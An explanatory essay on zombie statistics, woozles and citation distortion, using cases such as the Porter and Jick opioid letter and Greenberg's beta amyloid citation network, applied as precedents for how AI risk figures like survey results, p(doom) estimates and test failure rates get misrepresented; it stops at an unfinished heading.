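# Zombie Statistics and Citation Distortion as Precedents for AI Risk Figures

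## What are zombie statistics, woozles and citation distortions?

A zombie statistic is a false or unsupported number that stays in use after someone has refuted it. Medicine, criminology and social policy all have well-documented examples, and researchers in those fields have developed a few terms for how people come to believe unchecked numbers. The same terms may apply to artificial intelligence, because public argument about AI's dangers relies heavily on a few percentages taken from surveys, forecasts by well-known researchers and failure rates in laboratory tests. People often encounter these figures far from their original source. Careless repetition can make AI look either more or less dangerous than the evidence warrants.

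### Where the words come from

Writers applied the zombie metaphor to ideas before they applied it to numbers. In *Who are the zombie masters, and what do they want?*, Evans, Barer and colleagues (1993) used it for the people and organisations who kept reviving a proposal to charge Canadian patients for care, although policy-makers had repeatedly rejected it and analysts had refuted the claims made for it. Word Spy's entry for *zombie statistic* dates the metaphor's use for numbers to 1996, when a legal writer complained that an author named Bradley had revived the claim that as many as 30 percent of arrests came to nothing because of problems with the search. The figure appeared in a 1982 study by the US National Institute of Justice, and a Supreme Court justice cited it. The legal writer had already debunked it in 1983.

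Word Spy's definition of a zombie statistic also includes misleading numbers. A narrower definition, limited to false or unsupported numbers, is more useful because almost any true number misleads someone.

A mutant statistic is a number whose value or meaning changed as people repeated it. The term comes from the sociologist Joel Best. *Telling the Truth About Damned Lies and Statistics* (Best, 2001) contrasts such numbers with those that are "born bad" because they began as guesses or rested on dubious data. The book behind that essay, *Damned Lies and Statistics*, has a chapter on how statistics get mangled.

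The woozle effect occurs when repeated citation, usually without the original qualifications, makes a weakly supported claim look established. The name comes from *Winnie-the-Pooh* (1926), in which Pooh and Piglet follow the tracks of an imaginary animal, the woozle, around a clump of trees without realizing that the multiplying tracks are their own. Beverly Houghton coined the term at a criminology meeting in 1979, in a critique of the thin literature on men who batter their wives. A year later the sociologist Richard Gelles described how the effect develops. One investigator reports a finding with its qualifications, a second cites it without them, and others then cite both as if two studies agreed. His example was a 55 percent figure from his own small sample.

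The neurologist Steven Greenberg uses "citation distortion" to mean ways of citing that give a claim more authority than its data support. He developed the idea in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) by mapping who cited whom among the papers on one claim about a muscle disease. Citation distortion can produce the woozle effect, in which a weak claim looks solid.

### Four faults that people run together

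A number can be wrong at its source, change as people repeat it, carry authority that no evidence supports, or stay in use after it has been refuted. Notorious numbers tend to have several of these faults at once, which is why critics conflate them, but each fault can occur without the others.

A statistic can be wrong when it is first published, before anyone miscites or refutes it. In December 1970 William Corson wrote in *Penthouse* that at least 2,500,000 black Americans were hooked on heroin. The census of that year counted about 22.6 million black Americans, so his figure implied that roughly one in nine, including infants, was an addict, which can hardly have been true. Max Singer, a founder of the Hudson Institute, a policy research organisation, quoted the figure the next year in a footnote to an essay that Tufte (2006) reprints in full in *The Vitality of Mythical Numbers*. Singer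 copied the number correctly and treated it as a curiosity, so his footnote neither altered it nor gave it any authority.

Alteration alone can make a statistic false. In 1994 the Children's Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, stated that the number of children killed each year by guns had doubled since 1950. A 1995 journal article reworded this to say that the number had doubled *every year* since 1950. Starting from a single death in 1950, that would mean 2^45 deaths in 1995, or about 35 trillion. Even in 1965 it would mean 32,768 children killed, when the FBI identified 9,960 criminal homicides in the whole country, adults included. Best questions what the original figure showed, since the population grew by 73 percent over the same years and some increase was to be expected. But nothing in his account makes the original false, so the falsehood came from the rewording. A graduate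 student then copied the sentence into a dissertation prospectus with a footnote to the journal, which added a second fault by making an impossible number look scholarly.

The best example of a figure that gained unearned authority without being proven wrong comes from botany. Many publications state that lichens dominate 8 percent of the Earth's land surface. *Scientific telephone* (Drotos, Larson and McMullin, 2024) traces the figure to a 1974 seminar, where Vernon Ahmadjian, then a leading lichenologist, mentioned it to graduate students. Nobody asked where it came from. One of the students, Douglas Larson, repeated it in a 1986 conference talk and in the proceedings printed a year later, without crediting Ahmadjian. In 1995 Ahmadjian, evidently unaware that he was Larson's source, cited Larson for the figure in a letter in the journal *BioScience*, which gave the claim a respectable reference.

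Drotos and colleagues found the 8 percent lichen estimate in 76 peer-reviewed articles, which other publications had cited at least 4,125 times, though mostly for other reasons. Seventeen of the 76 changed the number, to anything from 6 to 10 percent. At least 18 replaced dominance with something else, such as cover or diversity, and at least 12 stated the estimate as a certainty. Many others kept the original meaning, but that version had no more evidence behind it. Nobody can call 8 percent false, because nobody has ever measured global lichen cover, and it may even be about right. But there is no evidence for it, and the number of citations hides this.

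Survival after refutation is the hardest fault to find on its own, because a refuted number was usually wrong at the source or miscopied. The exception is a number that was once correct but is now out of date. If a newspaper exactly quotes a city's correct census count and names the right census, the figure will still be false as a statement about the city today once a newer count is out. The editor's note in The Arizona Skeptic's *About "The Vitality of Mythical Numbers"* (1992) warned readers of this problem, since the statistics in Singer's essay were by then 21 years old.

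The distinctions affect which checks can catch an error. A correction from the Children's Defense Fund would not have fixed the 35 trillion figure, because the Fund never made that claim. Comparing the lichen articles with their cited sources would have revealed altered numbers and wording, but it would not have flagged an article that repeated the 8 percent exactly as Larson or Ahmadjian printed it. Finding the gap in the evidence would have required asking how Larson arrived at the figure.

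### Singer's mythical numbers

Singer's essay, published in the journal *The Public Interest* in spring 1971, is still the clearest demonstration that an outsider can refute a number without knowing where it came from. It challenged the common belief that heroin addicts stole two to five billion dollars' worth of property a year in New York City. The RAND research organisation and the US Attorney General both used estimates of this kind.

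The usual arithmetic began with 100,000 addicts, each with a habit costing $30 a day:

100,000 × $30 × 365 ≈ $1.1 billion a year

Addicts sell what they steal to a fence, a dealer in stolen goods, who pays a quarter of its value or less. So they must steal about four times what they spend, or $4 to $5 billion. Singer granted that one could refine this, since addicts spend part of their lives in jail, some of what they steal is cash, and many pay for heroin by dealing or prostitution. But he found that even a careful estimate along these lines came to around $1 billion.

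He then used the total value of stolen property as a ceiling on the addicts' share, since addicts cannot steal more than is stolen overall. No one had a trustworthy figure for that total either, so he made a generous estimate from quantities he roughly knew, such as the city's retail sales and number of households.

| Kind of theft | Singer's assumption | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | 1% of $15 billion in retail sales | $150 million |
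| Burglary | One household in five, 500,000 burglaries at $200 | $100 million |
| Mugging and robbery | One person in ten, 800,000 robberies at $100 | $80 million |
| Total | | $330 million |

The copy that Tufte reprints and the one in The Arizona Skeptic both put the robberies at $8 million, a multiplication error that one of Tufte's readers pointed out. The error does not affect the argument, and Singer's rounded total of $300 million fits either way. Even if addicts had committed all of these thefts, they would have stolen far less than $2 billion. Singer allowed for other crimes and thought $250 million was a better estimate, though perhaps still too high.

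He acknowledged that his inputs were also guesses, but the check is strong because the margin is so wide. Doubling every line in the table raises the ceiling to $660 million, a third of the lowest popular figure, $2 billion. For that figure to be right, every assumption would have to be about six times too low, and shops would have to lose 6 percent of their sales to shoplifters alone.

The check shows that the popular number was wrong but not which step in the arithmetic caused the error, and Singer's essay is less convincing on that question. He inferred that there were fewer addicts than people thought, perhaps 70,000. One of his supporting calculations took the 14,000 to 17,000 addicts in prison or compulsory treatment and assumed that an addict spends a quarter to a third of his time there. That gives between 42,000 and 68,000 addicts, so 70,000 is at the very top of what his own evidence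 allows. Even with 70,000 addicts, the original formula still yields about $3 billion. Most of the error must therefore lie in the other assumptions, chiefly that addicts pay for their heroin by stealing. Singer reported an estimate that people who work in the heroin trade, and get the drug in exchange for their services, use close to half of it.

Singer called such figures mythical numbers. The theft estimate was wrong at its source, and it gained unearned authority as each official who repeated it gave the next a reason to trust it. Singer also described a Senate committee under Estes Kefauver, which estimated that American gambling took in $20 billion a year. A staff member later explained that the committee had heard $12 billion from one source and $30 billion from another and picked a figure in between. Such figures also persisted, and thirteen years after Singer wrote, Reuter (1984),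 in *(Continued) Vitality of Mythical Numbers*, was still disputing the common estimates of heroin addiction and drug-related crime.

### Three kinds of AI risk figure

An AI risk figure is a number offered as evidence of how dangerous AI is. Such figures come in three kinds, and it helps to know what would make a figure true before asking whether it is a zombie or a mutant.

A survey result reports what a group of people answered. The best-known source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research organisation AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. A survey result is true if the stated share of respondents gave that answer to that question, which anyone with the data can check. It can be true even if every forecast in it turns out wrong. It is a separate claim that the respondents represent AI researchers in general, and its truth depends on whom the survey invited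 and who replied. Results about risk are easy to garble because they often contain two percentages, the share of respondents who gave an answer and the probability they gave. If the median answer to a question about catastrophe is 5 percent, at least half of the respondents gave 5 percent or more, but this does not mean that 5 percent of them expect a catastrophe.

A personal estimate is one person's stated probability. An estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe is usually called p(doom), but there is no agreed definition of "doom". One speaker may mean human extinction, while another includes a permanent loss of human control with everyone still alive. The time span may be this century, the next few decades, or all of the future. Some speakers also assume that someone builds extremely capable AI, while others allow for the possibility that nobody does. For example, a researcher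 might think catastrophe is 20 percent likely if such a system exists, and that there is a 50 percent chance one will exist by 2100. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker systems, that researcher can honestly report a p(doom) of either 20 percent or 10 percent.

Whether someone gave an estimate is therefore a separate question from whether the estimate is good. A recording or transcript settles whether the person gave that probability for that outcome and period. No document can settle whether the probability is a good one, and the event itself won't settle it neatly either, because a 10 percent forecast is compatible with the catastrophe happening or not happening.

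A measured test rate is the share of trials in which an AI system did something its testers were looking for, such as deceiving a user or helping with a dangerous request. The rate is right if another team using the same model version, prompts and scoring rule gets about the same share. It describes only those conditions. Testers often write prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, so a rate of 12 percent in such a test may be far above the rate ordinary users encounter.

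The opposite mistake, reading too much into a test with no failures, is as easy to make. A model that misbehaves in 3 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). A clean score on a test of that size therefore can't rule out a rate that would cause thousands of failures a day in a product used a few hundred thousand times a day.

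## How does a number change as it is repeated?

People who repeat a statistic tend to keep the number and shorten the rest of the sentence, which usually states the conditions under which the number holds. This usually does little harm, but sometimes the shortened sentence makes a different claim, and the number becomes a mutant statistic. Researchers on domestic violence and on painkillers have traced such changes closely enough to see where the conditions were dropped.

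### Best's four types of mutation

Best sorts mutations into generalisation, transformation, confusion and compounded error. Domestic violence is a good source of examples because Richard Gelles, whose 55 percent figure illustrated the woozle effect, later checked the numbers that campaigners in his field relied on. In *The Politics of Research*, Gelles (2007) examined nine common claims and concluded that most had no research behind them. He was not neutral, since he openly disputed the campaigners' theory of why men batter, but readers can check his account of where each figure started.

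Generalisation extends a finding to people it did not cover. Violence escalated for women who sought shelter from severe battering, but practitioners often assert that violence between partners always escalates, which holds only for those women. In a 1985 national survey, a third of the most frequent severe offenders had stopped over time.

Transformation changes what a number means without changing the number itself. Murray Straus, Gelles and Suzanne Steinmetz estimated in a 1980 book that husbands abused two million American women a year. They speculated that the number could be as high as four million if every respondent had told the truth and the survey had counted ex-husbands and boyfriends. Campaigners then presented this speculative upper limit as fact, stating that men beat four million women a year.

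Some fact sheets credit the FBI with the claim that someone beats an American woman every 15 seconds. The FBI keeps no data on domestic violence, and the claim comes from the same book. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the two-million estimate works out to one woman every 16 seconds. Other fact sheets give 9 seconds and cite a 1993 study by the Commonwealth Fund, a foundation. That study used the same questions but counted any push or slap as abuse, while Straus and his co-authors counted only acts likely to cause injury. Someone who sees both figures could easily conclude that the violence had got worse, when only the definition differs.

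Confusion happens when someone misunderstands a statistic and misstates it. The figure on child gun deaths is an example, because a writer mistook growth over a whole period for growth in every year.

In a compounded error, each mistake builds on the one before. For years campaigners said that domestic violence was the leading cause of injury to American women aged 15 to 44, ahead of car accidents, muggings and rapes combined. Gelles traced this to Evan Stark and Ann Flitcraft, who wrote, after a rather small survey of one emergency room, that domestic violence *may* be a more common cause of emergency room visits than those three things together. As people repeated the claim, they dropped the "may", extended it from one emergency room to the whole country, replaced visits with injuries, and turned a comparison with three causes into a ranking above all causes. Stark and Flitcraft themselves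 supplied the claim to the US Centers for Disease Control, whose staff included it in material for the Surgeon General, and people then attributed it to the Centers or the Surgeon General. Linda Saltzman of the Centers told every journalist who called to check that the agency did not recognise the claim as its own or as reputable.

### Child gun deaths, worked through

In Best's worst case, a small change in wording changed the meaning of the statistic. The Children's Defense Fund wrote: "The number of American children killed each year by guns has doubled since 1950." The journal article had: "Every year since 1950, the number of American children gunned down has doubled." In the Fund's sentence "each year" describes the killings, while in the article "every year" applies to the doubling.

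If N children died in 1950, the two claims come to this:

- Fund: 2 × N deaths in 1994
- Article: N × 2^(t − 1950) deaths in year t

The Fund's claim implies average growth of about 1.6 percent a year, since 2^(1/44) ≈ 1.016, while the article's claim implies 100 percent a year. Even starting from a single death in 1950, the article's version gives 2^33 deaths in 1983, or 8.6 billion, nearly twice the number of people then alive. In 1987 it gives 137 billion, which Best points out is more than the best estimates of how many humans have ever lived.

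The Fund's own claim was less alarming than it sounds. Because the population grew 73 percent over those 44 years, twice as many deaths means a rise of roughly 16 percent in deaths per person (2 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 1.16). A reader would also need to know who counted as a child, because some of the Fund's statistics on violence covered everyone under 25.

The arithmetic does not expose a second change. "Killed by guns" became "gunned down", which suggests murder, although counts of gunshot deaths often include suicides and accidents. This change does not produce an impossible number, so nobody would notice it without checking the Fund's yearbook. Best traced the figure to the yearbook only because the doubling was absurd. He first assumed that the student had miscopied the sentence, then found it word for word in the journal and wrote to the article's author, who named the Fund. If the article had said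 "tripled since 1950", he might well not have questioned it.

### Gelles's 55 percent

The figure behind the original woozle comes from Gelles's doctoral research on violence between husbands and wives, which he published as a book, *The Violent Home*, in 1974. His dissertation, *The Other Side of the Family* (Gelles, 1973), explains how he found his 80 families. He guessed at the time that perhaps one marriage in ten involved violence. At that rate, a random sample would have needed about 400 interviews to find 40 violent couples. He could not afford that many, so he looked for violent couples instead of sampling at random.

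A social work agency in Manchester, New Hampshire, asked its caseworkers to list families with serious conflict, and they listed some on no more than a hunch. Twenty of the listed families agreed to an interview. Another 20 came from the police log in Portsmouth, because the Manchester police would not cooperate. For each of these 40 families, the interviewers picked a neighbouring household, next door or across the street. They started with general questions about family problems and gradually moved to questions about violence. Only 14 of the 80 people they interviewed were husbands.

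| Group | Families | Families with at least one violent incident | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police log | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Neighbours of police families | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| Agency files | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Neighbours of agency families | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All | 80 | 44 | 55% |

The 55 percent therefore depends on how many families of each kind Gelles chose to interview. Violence had occurred in 29 of the 40 police and agency families (72.5 percent) and in 15 of the 40 neighbouring families (37.5 percent), and 55 is the midpoint because he interviewed equal numbers of each. If he had interviewed three neighbouring families for every police or agency family, the same rates would have produced about 46 percent. The figure also counts any push, kick or blow by either spouse at any time in the marriage, so it includes a couple with one shove in twenty years.

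Gelles warned that even the neighbours did not represent any general population, partly because the interviewers got to speak to only about one in ten of those they approached. He also gave reasons why the neighbours' rate might be too low, such as the embarrassment of admitting violence to a stranger. But these warnings are in the chapters. The abstract describes how he chose the families in one paragraph and gives the 55 percent in the next, so anyone who copied only the sentence with the number left out the sampling method.

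The first person Gelles named as having cited the figure without its qualifications was Straus, who had supervised the dissertation. Wiktionary's *Woozle effect* reprints the 1980 passage in which Gelles says Straus did this in 1974. Others then cited Gelles and Straus together, including Roger Langley and Richard Levy in their 1977 book *Wife Beating*. Nobody had to misquote the number for it to reach the point where, as Gelles wrote, "the qualified data gain the status of generalizable 'truth.'"

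Straus (1977) was more careful a few years later. It gave the figure as 54 percent and cautioned that nobody knew how representative the sample was, because it was a small, non-random sample of small-town New Hampshire families. In fact, half of the families lived in or around Manchester, the state's largest city. The caveat also left out the most important condition, that half of the families came from police and agency files because someone suspected trouble. A reader of this caveat would think of 54 percent as imprecise, when the sampling had pushed it upward.

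By then a much better number existed, based on interviews in early 1976 with a nationally representative sample of 2,143 couples. Straus, Gelles and Steinmetz reported in *Physical Violence in a Nationally Representative Sample of American Families* that 16 percent of the couples had experienced at least one violent act in the previous year and 28 percent at some point in the marriage. The 28 percent figure measures roughly the same thing as the 55 percent figure and is about half as large.

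They nevertheless guessed that the true rate was closer to 50 or 60 percent, partly because their pilot studies had led them to expect more. The guess had some basis, since people do hide violence from survey interviewers, and Gelles's slow, informal method may have drawn out admissions that a list of set questions would miss. But a sample half made up of suspected cases can't show how far a national survey falls short. The neighbours he interviewed would have been a fairer comparison, and their rate, 37.5 percent, is nearer to 28 than to 55. The other pilot study Straus described is also evidence against the higher guess. In it, 16 percent of university students reported that their parents had used physical force on each other during the student's last year of high school, which is exactly the national rate for one year. So the 55 percent figure still influenced how the researchers who produced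 it read the survey that should have replaced it.

### The Porter and Jick letter

The best-documented medical case made a danger look smaller than it was. It began with a letter of only five sentences, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed in 1980 under the title *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*. Its authors, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, had gone through the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among those 11,882, they reported four well-documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, or about one in 3,000.

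The number measures only how often hospital records noted a new addiction in patients who were there for brief stays. David Juurlink, a drug safety researcher at the University of Toronto, told CBS News that hospital databases in 1980 were too limited to rule out further cases, including any that doctors discovered after patients went home. The letter contained no evidence about people who take opioids at home for months for a bad back, but its title already left out the fact that the patients were in hospital.

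In 2017 the same journal published a count of the letter's citations by Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, a group led by Juurlink. According to the Daily Beast's *How a Doctor's Letter Kicked Off America's Opioid and Heroin Crisis*, 439 of the 608 articles that cited the letter (72.2 percent) used it as evidence that addiction was rare, and 491 (80.8 percent) did not mention that the patients were in hospital. At least 322 articles (439 + 491 − 608), more than half, did both. Citations rose considerably after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995.

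Some authors made larger errors than leaving out the hospital. One wrote that pain patients with no history of drug abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction", which turned a low count into zero. An article in *Seminars in Oncology* said the patients had cancer, although Porter and Jick had not mentioned their illnesses. Studies put the rate of citation errors in medicine at roughly 20 to 26 percent. *Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies* (Ngatuvai, Autrey and colleagues, 2021), a review of such errors, calls mistakes like the one about cancer "inaccurate population", because the cited article contains the result but for people unlike those the new article is about. Gelles's 55 percent was also applied to the wrong population, and a proofreader who compared only the digits would miss both errors.

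Leung and colleagues believe that the citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction. They counted what authors wrote, which doesn't measure how many prescriptions followed. Other evidence makes the link plausible. As they note, the manufacturer of OxyContin and three of its executives pleaded guilty in 2007 to federal charges of misleading regulators, doctors and patients about addiction, and Juurlink calls the letter the key piece of literature that helped manufacturers persuade ordinary doctors. Nobody knows how much of the harm would have happened without the letter. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets* reported that Jick came to regret how others had used it.

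The journal's editors responded with a note on the letter's web page, telling readers that others have "heavily and uncritically cited" the letter as evidence that addiction is rare with opioid therapy. In an editorial in the medical journal *BMJ*, the physician William Becker called the step unprecedented. The note will reach anyone who looks up the original, but not an author who copies the reference from another article.

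Press coverage then changed the count as well. BuzzFeed News' *How 2 Science Papers From The ‘80s Helped Spark The Opioid Crisis* reported that about 80 percent of the citations were uncritical and justified the use of the drugs. The analysis found that 72.2 percent cited the letter as evidence of low risk, and 80.8 percent did not mention that the patients were in hospital. The article, which was about careless citation, attached the number from one finding to the other. The difference is small and does not undermine the article's point.

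Whether the editors' note changed anything is unclear. A fair test would compare the share of misleading citations before and after 2017, and allow for publicity about the opioid crisis, which would have made authors more careful anyway. The only evidence here is an anecdote. *The opioid epidemic*, a review that appeared in November 2017, months after the note, stated that only four of the 11,882 patients had well-documented addiction "after leaving the hospital". Porter and Jick had not followed patients after discharge, which was the letter's main limitation, so the letter can't support this claim. The passage may predate the note, and it brings up the letter to explain how attitudes had changed, not to recommend opioids. The example shows only that a wrong version could still get into print. Corrections in general have a mixed record.

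### A checklist of what gets lost

Across these cases, figures lost six kinds of detail, and AI risk figures can lose the same ones. A survey percentage needs to be reported with who responded and what they were asked, a p(doom) with its outcome and time span, and a test rate with the number and kind of trials.

| Item | What to ask | What went missing |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Whom or what did the researchers study? | Half of Gelles's families came from police and agency files; Porter and Jick's patients were in hospital |
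| Denominator | Out of how many, and out of which group? | Child gun deaths doubled while the population grew by 73 percent |
| Question asked | What exactly did the researchers ask or count? | Porter and Jick counted addictions noted in hospital records, not all the addictions that followed treatment |
| Outcome | What counts as a case? | One push at any time in a marriage counted as violence; "killed by guns" became "gunned down" |
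| Time span | Over what period? | "Doubled since 1950" became "doubled every year"; 16 percent in a year and 28 percent ever describe the same couples |
| Source | Who first produced the number, and how? | One emergency room's survey circulated under the Surgeon General's name |

Best doubted that anyone could write a complete list of the flaws in statistics, and this one is not meant to be complete. It covers what people drop when they repeat a number, not whether the number was any good at the start. The last row often helps with that second question, though, because asking how someone produced a figure shows whether they measured anything.

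Some of these omissions are also easier to miss than others. The gun statistic became impossible once its time span was dropped, and anyone could show this with simple arithmetic. Gelles's figure and the Porter and Jick letter were still believable when repeated without the populations they described, so a reader would have to open the original to notice that the claim had been broadened.

With all six details restored, the 55 percent figure would read something like this: in interviews in 1970s New Hampshire with one member of each of 80 families, half of which Gelles had chosen from police and social work files, 44 people described at least one push, blow or worse between husband and wife at some time in the marriage. That takes over forty words, and few writers will give so much room to an opening statistic. A shorter version would have to keep, above all, the mention of police and social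 work files, because choosing families from them raised the figure most.

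## How can citation alone make a weak claim look established?

Gelles's 55 percent and the Porter and Jick letter gained authority as people dropped the conditions attached to them. A claim can also gain authority without being reworded, if authors keep citing one another for it. To study this, Greenberg collected the English-language papers in PubMed that stated one medical claim and traced their supporting citations.

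### The claim and its network

One claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease, is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its part in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles treated this claim as likely or established, and it shaped research and treatment trials. If β amyloid did not harm patients' muscles, a drug aimed at it would not help them.

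Greenberg began with 766 papers on muscle disease and three related molecules: β amyloid, the larger protein it comes from, and the RNA that codes for that protein. He kept the 242 that discussed whether these molecules were abnormally present in patients' muscle fibres. He copied the relevant statements and their citations from each paper, then built a network in which each paper is a point and each citation is an arrow to an earlier paper. Of the 675 citations, 636 supported the claim that the molecules were abnormally present, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical.

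He also sorted the papers by whether they contained experimental data on patients' muscle, reviewed the disease, or described experiments on cells and animals. This separates papers that supply evidence from papers that only pass it on. In *Unintended Consequences*, an adapted book extract, the physiologist Gareth Leng and the citation researcher Rhodri Leng write that only 12 papers had investigated the claim directly, and that six supported it and six did not.

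### How citation paths multiply

A citation path is a chain of citations leading from a later paper back to an earlier one. Paths multiply much faster than citations. For example, suppose one paper reports an experiment and two reviews cite it. Five papers then each cite both reviews, and five later papers each cite all five of those.

| Group | Citations the group makes | Paths from each paper to the experiment | Paths from the group |
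|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reviews | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 papers | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 later papers | 25 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 37 | | 62 |

Each of the last five papers has ten paths to the experiment, because it can go through any of five papers and then through either review. The total also depends on which chains one counts. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to two farming statistics. It counts a chain from A to B to C as three paths: A to B, B to C, and the whole chain. Counted that way, the example has 147 paths, of which 62 end at the experiment.

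If five more papers cite all of the last five, they add 25 citations and 250 paths, bringing the network to 62 citations and 312 paths to the experiment. There is still only one experiment, but someone who has read every paper may feel that many researchers have confirmed the result. That is double-counting, or treating several reports that share one source, or that influenced one another, as independent evidence.

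Greenberg found the same kind of growth. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths increased 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths. These totals are weak evidence of how strongly anyone believed the claim, because a path count rises steeply whenever papers cite others that cite many more. They are more useful for finding which papers most of the paths pass through.

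### Four supportive papers and six critical ones

Greenberg identified the authorities in the network with a method that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg developed for ranking web pages. A paper's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the papers that cite it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the papers it cites. A computer starts every score at 1 and repeats the two sums, rescaling as it goes, until the ranking stops changing.

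In the invented network, before the extra five papers are added, the experiment starts with an authority score of 2 because two reviews cite it. The reviews and the first five papers start with 5 each. After a second round, without rescaling, the experiment has 4, each review has 50, and each of the first five papers has 125. The experiment is the only paper with evidence, yet it ranks lowest of all the cited papers. Kleinberg's scores depend only on who cites whom, so a paper can score as an authority on a question without containing any data about it.

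In the real network, the ten highest-ranking papers all presented the claim as true, but only four contained data from patients' muscle. Five described cell or animal experiments, and one was a review.

The four papers with data all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same results without citing each other. According to Greenberg, the papers also had serious technical weaknesses. They did not report how many fibres contained the molecules, and their chemical tests could not reliably distinguish β amyloid from its precursor.

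Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three, from independent laboratories, examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and no more than five in any of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands. Two more, from the same laboratory as the four supportive papers, reported that the precursor and its RNA also appear in regenerating muscle fibres in other muscle diseases. Finding them in these patients may therefore show only that the muscle is repairing itself.

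Those ten papers received 214 citations between them. The four supportive papers got 94 percent, about 50 each, and the six critical papers got 6 percent, about two each. This is citation bias, which means citing studies that support a claim and ignoring those that weaken it. The favoured laboratory wrote two of the neglected papers, so hostility to a rival laboratory cannot explain the bias. One of those two papers reported that immune cells invading the muscle make β amyloid in all the inflammatory muscle diseases. Its authors never cited that result, although they cited other data papers on β amyloid 104 times.

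The bias was even stronger where researchers needed to justify a line of work. In 17 papers, scientists presented cells or animals that overproduce these molecules as models of the disease. Of their 32 citations to the ten data papers, 31 went to the four supportive ones. If the molecules appear whenever muscle regenerates, such an animal is no better a model of this disease than of many others. Several of the 17 papers became authorities, so researchers could cite them for a claim about patients that had not been tested in those papers.

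### One review and 63 percent of the paths

Amplification occurs when citations to papers that contain no data on a claim make the claim look better supported. In this network, it depended on a few reviews. One review from 2001 lay on 63 percent of citation paths, compared with about 2 percent for papers that Greenberg picked at random. Four reviews by one research group together lay on 95 percent, compared with 8 percent for four random papers.

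Suppose that in the invented network a second experiment contradicts the first and neither review cites it. None of the ten later papers then has a path to it, and an author who relies on the reviews will not learn that it exists. If one review had cited it, 31 paths would lead to it, half as many as lead to the first experiment. Later authors can therefore produce a one-sided literature without being biased, because the reviewers have already chosen which experiments to cite.

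Leng and Leng write that the four reviews cited the supportive data papers and none of the unsupportive ones. That is nearly right, but one of the four, from 1995, did cite an unsupportive paper, presenting it as support.

### When the citation misstates its source

Citation diversion means citing a source while changing what it says. The paper cited in that review had found neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and had found them in only a "few fibres" of the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Greenberg grants that it is debatable whether a few fibres in two patients count as confirmation. But one author cited the paper as showing that the precursor had accumulated in patients' vacuolated fibres (fibres with small holes in them), which is harder to defend. In the three negative patients, between 1.4 and 5 percent of the fibres had such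 holes, and none of those contained the precursor.

Those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths over the next ten years. Later authors in these chains could repeat the error just by trusting a paper whose author had misread a source.

In the most extreme case of diversion that Leng and Leng describe, Andreas Stang published a critique of a scale widely used in medicine to judge the quality of studies, and concluded that the scale was unacceptable. He and his colleagues later read 96 systematic reviews that cited the critique and found that 94 cited it as though it supported using the scale.

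A subtler distortion, citation transmutation, turns a hypothesis into a stated fact through citation alone. In the muscle-disease network, this happened to the idea that β amyloid builds up before anything else goes wrong in the fibre. The order matters because a change that comes first might cause the damage, while a later one cannot have started it. One paper proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it for the unqualified statement that the deposits come before the holes. Campaigners dropped a "may" in the same way when they repeated Stark and Flitcraft's finding about emergency rooms.

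Twenty-seven papers stated some version of this idea, with 37 citations as support. Nine of these were dead-end citations, which lead to a paper that does not address the point. Greenberg also found that seven papers formatted references to conference abstracts as though they were full papers, 17 times in total. Abstracts give few details of methods and data, so a reader of the reference list would think the evidence had passed a stricter check than it had.

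### What happened when he removed the bias

Greenberg then tested whether citation bias was enough to explain which papers had become authorities. He simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical findings its author could have known about at the time. In this network, five of the six neglected data papers became authorities alongside the supportive ones.

Part of this result is arithmetic, because authority scores consist of citations and the simulation added citations. But it does show that the critical papers were obscure because of other people's choices about what to cite. The simulation only counts citations, so it can't support his conclusion that belief would have been evenly balanced between the claim and its denial without citation bias. Readers who knew both sets of findings could have compared the experiments and decided that one set was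 better.

He also looked at whether the distortions reached research funders. Under the Freedom of Information Act, he requested 27 grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and received nine, all of which had won funding. Eight of the nine contained citation bias or unsupported statements of the kinds described above. Applicants cited data papers on the claim 23 times. Twenty of these citations were to supportive papers, two presented a critical paper as supportive, and one reported critical findings accurately.

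One applicant for NIH funding called the build-up of precursor fragments an early event in the disease, "justifying our focused investigation of Aβ", and cited two papers for it. The first had offered it only as a hypothesis. The second had called it likely, citing the first. This distorted version of the literature was part of the case for funding more work on the claim, though nobody knows whether the NIH would have refused the money if the applicants had cited the papers critical of the claim.

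### Why authors join in

Most of these authors may not have meant to mislead anyone. A researcher who finds β amyloid in muscle can write for years about what it does there, while one who doesn't find it has little more to write about. Greenberg found only one later paper in which an author repeated their own earlier critical finding. Readers usually doubt a claim until they see good evidence for it, but when many papers repeat a claim, readers treat it as true until someone disproves it.

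He suggests that the result was an information cascade, in which people set aside their own information because the prevailing view seems more reliable. A researcher who privately doubts the claim sees twenty papers that accept it, reasonably supposes that twenty groups know more than one, and accepts it too. The next doubter sees twenty-one papers. If most of the twenty groups reasoned the same way, their agreement is almost no evidence for the claim. Funding adds to the pressure, since the NIH asks applicants for a strong hypothesis based on the current literature.

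Limited space also contributes. Leng and Leng report a study of 1,523 clinical trials, which typically cited two earlier trials on the same question, however many existed. An author choosing two papers out of twenty will find the familiar ones most easily.

### One claim, one reader

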